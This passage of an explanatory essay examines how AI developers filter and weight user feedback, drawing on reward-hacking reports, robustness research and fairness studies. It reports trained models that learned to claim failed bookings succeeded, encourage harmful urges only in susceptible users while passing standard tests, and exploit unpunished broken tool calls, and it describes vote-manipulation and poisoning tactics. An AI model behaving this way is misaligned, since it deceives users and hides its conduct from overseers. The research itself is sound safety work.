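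Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, since real users are less forgiving than a benchmark. This is true only of failures that users notice and the developer keeps in the data. Users may well have complained about the broken tool calls, but the complaints couldn't correct Composer while Cursor was discarding the examples. Cursor has since reported reward hacking by Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, which had no users to complain.

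### When discarding failures makes them more common

Controlled experiments on mathematics and programming models show the same effect. The software cuts off any answer that exceeds a maximum length. A cut-off answer usually gets a failing score even if the model was on the right track, so some developers leave such answers out of training.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a team's attempt at this with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The model's finished answers became more accurate, but it finished fewer answers, and its overall accuracy fell. The team called this a form of reward hacking and kept the cut-off answers in its final training.

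Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, saw a more extreme case on programming problems, where the share of cut-off answers rose to nearly 100%. They also worked out why. If cut-off answers score zero, then

overall score = P(finished) × average score of finished answers

A model's overall score is the share of answers it finishes multiplied by the average score of those answers. If cut-off answers are discarded, training raises only the average. Suppose one version of a model finishes 90% of its answers with an average score of 0.5, and another finishes 10% with an average of 0.9. The first version has the higher overall score (0.45 compared with 0.09), but training without the cut-off answers favours the second.

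Keeping everything also worked poorly, because the noisy scores made training collapse repeatedly. Training uses a second network, the critic, to predict the score for each task, and the model learns from the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In the best of the three approaches, Zhou and colleagues let the critic learn from cut-off answers but kept them out of the model's own updates. The critic then predicted low scores for tasks the model often failed to finish, which made finishing more rewarding. This reduced the problem, but cut-off answers still surged once late in training.

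Discarding feedback sometimes helps. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that leaving out cut-off answers improved training when the length limit was about 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000. At the shortest limit, the failing scores given to cut-off answers were mostly noise.

The same danger applies to trust weights whenever the model's own behaviour affects whose feedback counts. For example, a filter that drops insulting messages could hide complaints from the users the model annoyed most. If newcomers' votes barely count, a model that can recognise newcomers loses little by giving them worse answers. Excluding users who turn on Privacy Mode carries less of this risk, because Composer can't easily cause someone to turn it on. Developers can check for the problem by tracking the share of feedback each filter removes across model versions, since a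 rising share may mean the model has learned to trigger the filter.

### Learning which users are easy to please

A model can also raise its score by manipulating the people who give feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model over several rounds on simulated users' reactions. They built four environments:

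- In therapy conversations, users described urges such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool always failed. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree with users' views, however extreme.

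At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy test more realistic by mixing in users who preferred good advice. The model received a short description of each user, which might suggest they were easily persuaded or independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the susceptible users, even when they made up just 2% of users, and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions didn't portray them as gullible. After training, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the change.

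Attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy test, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking test the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political tests, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. Treating the removed conversations as negative examples, much as Cursor did with broken tool calls, wasn't clearly better than discarding them.

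Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they tested only simulated users, some of whom they acknowledge were unrealistic. The 2% result makes this limitation less important, since only a few real users would have to react as the simulated ones did.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) extended the comparison between susceptible and other users to the advice and political tests. The original tests included only susceptible users, and nothing in the prompt clearly identified them as susceptible. The new study found that safety training could make harmful behaviour less or more likely, depending on the design of the environment. Developers therefore can't assume that a model with good safety training will be safe to train on user feedback.

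Trust weights are only a crude remedy. Halving the weight of susceptible users would be roughly like halving their number, which may not be enough if 2% is already too many. Setting their weight to zero would remove the reward for manipulating them, but the developer would first have to identify them, and they would lose any say in how the model treats them.

### Should the developer keep the rule secret?

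Keeping the rule secret can stop people from exploiting it, but not the model, which can find loopholes by trial and error. Composer learned this way that broken tool calls went unpunished, without needing to read Cursor's code.

The case for keeping the rule secret from users is stronger. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. It cites research showing that RLHF can behave like a Borda count, an election in which candidates earn points according to their rank. A voter can then help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last. Someone who doesn't know the rule is less likely to try this. Similarly, simulated attackers on Chatbot Arena used the public leaderboard to make their votes look normal.

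Community Notes is the main example of openness. X publishes its scoring code, and researchers have used it to study low-effort attacks that get poor notes published. X's defence, a score based on requested ratings, doesn't depend on secrecy, because attackers who know about it still can't choose which notes they are asked to rate. Independent researchers also used the public code to find out how often helpful notes go unpublished, which X might not have disclosed itself.

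A chatbot's developer would gain less from publishing its code, because users' votes are attached to private conversations, so outside researchers would have to test the code on simulated data. Publication would also make reputations and reliability scores easier to game, though not a random dictatorship with fixed weights.

A reasonable compromise is to publish what raises or lowers a person's weight and how long newcomers have to wait, but keep the gold items and exact detection thresholds secret. The developer can then choose at random which votes to check, so that even attackers who know about the checks can't behave well only on the votes that will be checked.

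## Does the gain in robustness justify the bias that weighting introduces?

The answer depends on what people are voting on and how many attackers there are. Down-weighting people who disagree with the majority helps on factual questions if the majority is right. On questions of taste, it usually distorts the result more than a small attack would, because it discounts honest minorities along with the attackers. Researchers have measured the effect on minorities in federated learning and paid annotation. Several remedies reduce it, but many require the developer to know which group a person belongs to, and attackers can lie about that.

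### How common must attackers be before a filter helps?

Suppose users choose between two styles of answer, A and B. For 80% of users the chance of picking A is 0.9, and for the other 20% it is 0.1. True support for A is therefore

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Now suppose 5% of all accounts belong to attackers who always vote for B. With equal weights, measured support falls to 0.95 × 0.74 = 0.70. The developer responds with a filter that gives less weight to people who often disagree with the majority. The filter can't tell the attackers from the honest minority, who also mostly vote for B, so it cuts the weight of both to a quarter. Measured support becomes

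(0.76 × 0.9 + 0.0475 × 0.1) / (0.76 + 0.0475 + 0.0125) = 0.84

Here 0.76 is the majority's weight, 0.0475 the minority's and 0.0125 the attackers'. The attack caused an error of 0.04, and the filter replaced it with an error of 0.10 in the other direction. If attackers make up a share a of accounts, the two results are

equal weights: 0.74 · (1 − a)

with the filter: 0.725 · (1 − a) / (0.85 − 0.6a)

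| Attackers' share | Support with equal weights | Error | Support with the filter | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 11% | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The errors with and without the filter are equal when attackers make up about 11% of voters. Below that share, the error is smaller without the filter. If the attackers vote for A instead, the filter treats them as ordinary members of the majority and makes the result worse at every share.

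These errors carry over into training. A reward model usually turns support p into a difference in reward of ln(p / (1 − p)). The true difference between A and B is 1.05. The 5% attack reduces it to 0.86, while the filter raises it to 1.66. With the filter, any other signal that favours B, such as one for accuracy, has to be much stronger to outweigh the preference for A.

Eleven percent is a lot of attackers for a popular service as a whole, but not for an obscure subject. If 50 honest people vote on such a subject and about 37 of them choose answer A, 25 fake accounts are enough to put answer B ahead. If the filter still cut the attackers' weight to a quarter, they would need 121 accounts. At the average US price of $0.26 per phone verification, that raises the cost of the attack from about $7 to $31. A filter that looks only at votes on this subject wouldn't raise the cost even that much,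 because once 25 attackers have made B the more popular answer, it starts cutting the weight of A's supporters.

### The same votes on a question of fact

Now suppose A and B are two answers about whether it is safe to combine two medicines. The right target is 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is, instead of the 74% of votes that honest users give to A. The table uses the same votes, with 5% attackers.

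| What is being decided | Target | Error with equal weights | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matter of taste | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| A fact, and A is correct | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| A fact, and B is correct | 0 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The filter nearly halves the error if A is correct, because it gives less weight to dissenters who are wrong, but if B is correct it penalises the only people who know the answer. The developer can't tell from the votes alone which row applies, and so needs outside evidence, such as a test result or an expert's verdict.

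On matters of taste, no outside evidence would justify giving less weight to users with minority preferences. They are right about what they like, and a developer who discounts their feedback changes whose preferences the model serves.

### Honest participants who resemble attackers

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes a direct test of this problem in federated learning. An attacker labelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, while ten honest participants had correctly labelled photos of the same airline's planes. Krum, which uses whichever update lies closest to its neighbours, never selected an update from the attacker or the ten honest participants. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the honest ten took part in the same round.

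Excluding these people can also weaken the defence. In other tests, the attack became less effective as honest participants held more of the rare photos, because training on the correct labels tended to undo the attacker's work. A more careful attacker, who limited the size of each update, got past Krum, which then made the attack stronger by discarding honest updates and accepting the poisoned one.

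The researchers also measured what the excluded participant loses. They gave 90 participants similar data and gave one of them an extra 588 correctly labelled photos of WOW Airlines planes. With Krum, the attack failed, but the model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model recognised them better but also learned the attacker's error. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites similar findings for minority groups. Robust rules can mistake these groups' data for an attack because it is statistically rare.

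The conflict is greatest when a system deliberately gives more influence to people whom the model serves badly. One way is to multiply each participant's update by the model's loss on that participant's data. The participants whom the model serves badly then send the largest updates, which a limit on update size will reject. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happened on four datasets under seven attacks, with ten honest and four malicious participants in each round. The table shows the range across the datasets. Its middle column covers the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss.

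| Screening method | Honest high-loss updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| H-nobs (rejects large updates) | 22–36% | 61–69% |
| BOBA (rejects implausible mixtures of data) | 0–6% | 14–37% |
| FUSE | 0–10% | 86–99.8% |

Under its worst attack, H-nobs rejected up to 92% of the high-loss honest updates. In Sun and colleagues' method, FUSE, the server keeps 20 trusted examples of each category and checks whether an update could have come from some mixture of those categories, so an unusual but honest mixture can pass. FUSE also rejects updates that are implausibly large even for a participant with a high loss.

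FUSE shows that a developer doesn't always have to give up fairness for robustness. But on news articles, one attack got past it completely, and in its worst case it rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates. An attack designed to imitate plausible mixtures cut accuracy on colour photos from 82.4% to 65.6%. Like FLTrust, FUSE works only if the server has suitable trusted data.

FUSE also needs an estimate of how many attackers to expect, and overestimating reduces the influence of honest participants. Sun and colleagues left the setting at four while they reduced the real number of attackers from four to zero, and FUSE rejected honest participants in place of the missing attackers. In the worst case, the share of their intended influence that honest participants kept fell from 84% to 61%. The model stayed just as robust, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the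 loss.

### Filters that remove dissenters and keep spammers

Paid annotation has the same problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways of scoring raters, two of which depend on agreement with other people. The third, MACE, extends Dawid and Skene's approach by estimating how often each person answers without trying. The tests used two datasets in which other teams had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were harmful. The other was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 40 of them spammers.

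Removing the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters worked best. With every method, removing more than about 5% moved the average answer further from the honest raters' average. The true shares of spammers were 15% and 19%, so a developer who knew these shares and removed that many raters would still have made the average worse. On the survey of workers, no method identified spammers more accurately than assuming that everyone was honest.

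The methods failed because they flag unusual answers, and most real spammers gave answers much like everyone else's. The spammers who did stand out were unusually repetitive. In a simulation, the filters caught people who clicked at random but mostly missed those who always chose the most popular answer. The methods can therefore give a good score to an attacker who makes no effort and a bad score to an honest person with unusual views. This evidence is limited, since Fleisig and colleagues found that only two of the 22 datasets they considered still included the spammers' answers.

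Some disagreement, however, doesn't reflect a real point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, which suggests that removing inconsistent raters wouldn't silence a particular group. Consistent raters did judge more content harmful, though, and nobody has yet shown that removing the others produces a better reward model.

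### Do raters represent the people a model serves?

Hired raters can skew a model's training even if the developer weights them all equally. Lambert lists as open questions who supplies the industry's preference data and how many people it takes to represent a population. Some of the best public evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from around the world talked to 21 language models and rated the answers.

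In simulations based on these ratings, small groups chose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the US sample as a whole was less satisfied than when 100 representative Americans chose. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction was slightly higher than with the representative group, so a developer that checked only the average would have preferred the all-white group, even though people who weren't white were worse off.

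Even the most popular model left many people dissatisfied. US participants chose it at most 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. The participants were all English-speaking online workers, so the dataset is better evidence of how raters differ from one another than of how they differ from the public.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM to test a correction. They borrowed a lottery that organisers use to select citizens' assemblies, and set quotas for seven traits, including age, religion and education, to match US adults. They then trained Llama models in several ways. One version learned from all 1,394 raters, with every comparison weighted equally. Another learned only from a panel of 145 people drawn by the lottery. A third kept everyone but weighted each person by their chance of being drawn.

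GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers against 75 principles that a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans had helped write. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the panel version won 62% of its comparisons with the ordinary version, and the weighted version won 52%.

It's unclear how much of this came from better representation. Sana and colleagues proved that the weighted version has the same training objective as the average of all possible panels, so the large gap between 62% and 52% must have other causes. They drew only one panel, which may have been lucky. Unlike the ordinary version, both corrected versions also gave each person equal total weight before applying the quotas. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the US part of the study.

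Attackers can also exploit the correction. On average, a rater had about a 10% chance of being selected, but someone in a very scarce category could have a chance near 100%, and so nearly ten times the average weight. If people report their own age and religion, an attacker can claim to belong to whichever group is hardest to find.

### Wikipedia's newcomers

Wikipedia's popularity grew exponentially between 2005 and 2007, and editors responded by filtering volunteers' contributions with tools that predicted which edits were damaging and sent standard warnings. *ORES* (2019), a paper on machine learning in Wikipedia, reports that the community prioritized removing damage efficiently over giving newcomers a good experience. It describes the resulting process as often hostile and largely unchanged more than a decade later.

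*Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) cites earlier research in which newcomers became less engaged as quality control increased. Well-meaning newcomers write many of the edits that Wikipedia's software flags as "maybe damaging". But the 2020 study found that flagging could make the treatment of editors fairer at one threshold and less fair at another. Developers therefore can't assume that a filter's bias stays the same when they adjust its sensitivity.

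Other evidence suggests that some kinds of screening do little harm. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia that began holding some edits for review before publishing them. Newcomers became less likely to return, but the effect was extremely small. The quality of contributions also barely changed, so the editions gained little from the extra work. Helping newcomers may not reduce rejections. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) tested a special homepage for new editors in an experiment and found no difference in how often other people undid their edits.

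Chatbot users usually aren't told when the developer ignores their votes, so they are less likely than Wikipedia's newcomers to leave in frustration, but they also can't object. Any reputation system that limits fake accounts has to withhold influence from honest newcomers too.

### Equal say or more say for the competent?

The argument for equal say is that a shared model's answers affect everyone who uses it. If people disagree about humour or tone, nobody is an expert on what someone else should like. Giving some people more weight means deciding whose preferences matter more. Equal weights are also easy to explain, and nobody at the company has to judge who is competent.

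Counting votes equally doesn't give people an equal say, because heavy users have more influence than others, attackers can open extra accounts, and the many people who never vote have no influence. These are reasons to cap each person's influence and correct for who responds, but not to give experts more weight on matters of taste.

The argument for competence weighting is strongest for factual questions. Someone who votes for the wrong answer about combining medicines still wants the model to give the right one, so ignoring that vote serves the voter's interests. Kirk and colleagues point out that people's preferences can conflict with their interests when they are short-sighted or lack information, and ask whether there should be limits on "legitimate" feedback. The users who enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery are an example of this conflict.

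Supporters of equal say have a strong reply. Developers usually infer competence from agreement with the majority, with their own staff or with chosen experts, and any of these groups can share a blind spot. Knowing the facts also doesn't give someone authority over other people's values. A surgeon knows more than a patient about the risks of an operation, but the patient decides whether the benefits are worth those risks. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about disagreements before combining people's preferences.

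Both arguments can be right, because they mostly apply to different questions. A developer could weight people's ratings of correctness by their competence and count their ratings of style equally. But a single thumbs-down may mean that an answer was wrong, rude or too long. One solution is to have tests or vetted reviewers reject incorrect answers first, and then count users' votes equally among the answers that remain. This won't settle every question, because some, such as whether an answer is harmful, depend partly on facts and partly on values.

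### Comparing people with their own group

If a minority consistently disagrees with the majority, a developer can estimate each person's reliability by comparing them with others in the same group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this by adapting MACE to estimate a separate right answer for each group. It assumes that a rater either gives their own group's answer or isn't trying.

The NUTMEG paper tested the method on simulated ratings of 500 items, with five ratings per item, from 150 people split 80/20 as in the example above. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods got more of the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy for the majority. NUTMEG's estimates of how often each person was trying correlated at 0.81 with the true rates, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

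Small groups need many more ratings. With five ratings per item, NUTMEG was 92% accurate for a minority that made up 30% of raters. For a minority of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 ratings per item to do as well. If raters are assigned at random, 59% of items with five ratings have no ratings from a 10% minority.

On real ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's output predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on the alternatives, but they weren't significantly better at predicting judgments of offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that disagreement about offensiveness didn't follow demographic lines in their data.

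Small groups are also easier to take over. Suppose the earlier example has 1,000 honest users, 200 of them in the minority. To reverse the minority's verdict, an attacker needs just over 160 fake accounts claiming to belong to it, compared with just over 640 to reverse the majority's. Fixing each group's total influence at its share of the population stops fake accounts from increasing that influence, but attackers can still choose which group to join. If the 5% who vote for B claim to be in the minority, measured support for A is 0.736, almost exactly right. If they claim to be in the majority, it is 0.70, no better than with equal weights.

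### A minimum weight for everyone

A developer can also limit how far any filter cuts a person's weight. If the lowest weight in the example is a half instead of a quarter, the filter estimates support for A at 0.79 with 5% attackers. The error falls from 0.10 to 0.05, close to the 0.04 that the attack causes with equal weights. The filter now starts to help when attackers reach about 6%, instead of 11%.

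However, fake accounts get the minimum weight too. If the minimum is a half, 10,000 fake accounts count for at least as much as 5,000 honest people with full weight. In the Influence Limiter example, new accounts began with a weight of only 0.0001. A high minimum is safe only for accounts that are expensive to create, such as paid subscriptions, or that have already passed some check.

### Keeping the disagreement

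Other methods avoid reducing everyone's votes to a single verdict. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer decides how many jury seats go to people with particular characteristics. The software then repeatedly draws juries with that make-up, predicts each juror's judgment and reports the median of the juries' average verdicts.

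In the example, juries that mirror the population would give A an average support of 0.74, and juries with half their seats reserved for the minority would give it 0.50. The method doesn't show which division is fair, but it makes the developer choose one openly. Reserving seats also gives attackers a reason to target them. If a group has five raters and one is an attacker, the attacker will fill a fifth of that group's seats on average.

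Distributional reward models give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes three types. Some estimate an average and a spread, some estimate the probability of each grade, and some combine several models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. The paper reports that, in one earlier study, a model of the first type performed about as well as an ordinary reward model.

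Such a model can't always learn the spread from votes. If A has 74% support, its average lead over B could be 0.64 with a spread of 1, or 1.29 with a spread of 2. Pooled votes also look the same whether everyone has a 74% chance of choosing A or the population is split as in the example. The developer has to see several votes from the same people to tell the difference.

Modelling disagreement may help against attackers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that they can't exploit average behaviour if the system represents people's differences explicitly. But modelling disagreement also gives attackers an easier goal. Suppose the developer has the model hedge whenever at least 10% of voters dissent. An attacker then needs only a tenth of the votes to make an established fact look controversial, compared with more than half to win outright.

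Personal models reduce this bias the most, because they don't need one answer for everyone. In the example, a single model that always gives answer A satisfies 74% of the preferences, while separate models for the two groups would satisfy 90%. Personal models also limit the damage an attacker can do, as private adapters do in federated learning. But most people give too little feedback to train one, and some of that feedback is unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same PRISM rater scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. Personal models could also make it easier to flatter or manipulate the users who reward such behaviour.

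### Checking whom a filter removes

Developers can record whose feedback each filter removes, whatever method they choose, much as Sun and colleagues did. Useful comparisons include newcomers against established users, one language against another, and people the model serves badly against everyone else. This doesn't take much data. If a filter removes 20% of newcomers and 5% of other users, a random sample of 200 from each group is enough to measure the gap to within about 6 percentage points.

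*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), a study of more than 33,000 newcomers, warns against counting how many people have had at least one edit rejected, because people who edit more are more likely to have a rejection even if their work is just as good. With a 5% chance of rejection per edit, someone who makes 20 edits has a 64% chance of at least one rejection. The study also separates edits that newcomers reversed themselves, usually within minutes, from those that other people rejected. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to compare rejection rates per vote and leave out votes that users changed on their own.

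Rejection rates can't show whether the removed feedback was any good. To find out, the developer would have to review a sample by hand, or train one model with the filter and one without it and ask people from the affected groups to compare them. The comparison can also reveal an attack that most filters miss, described in *Fairis* (2026), in which attackers leave a model's overall accuracy almost unchanged but make it treat some groups worse. Rules such as Krum don't detect the attackers' updates because they measure distance and not fairness, so *Fairis* proposes weighting participants by a fairness score.
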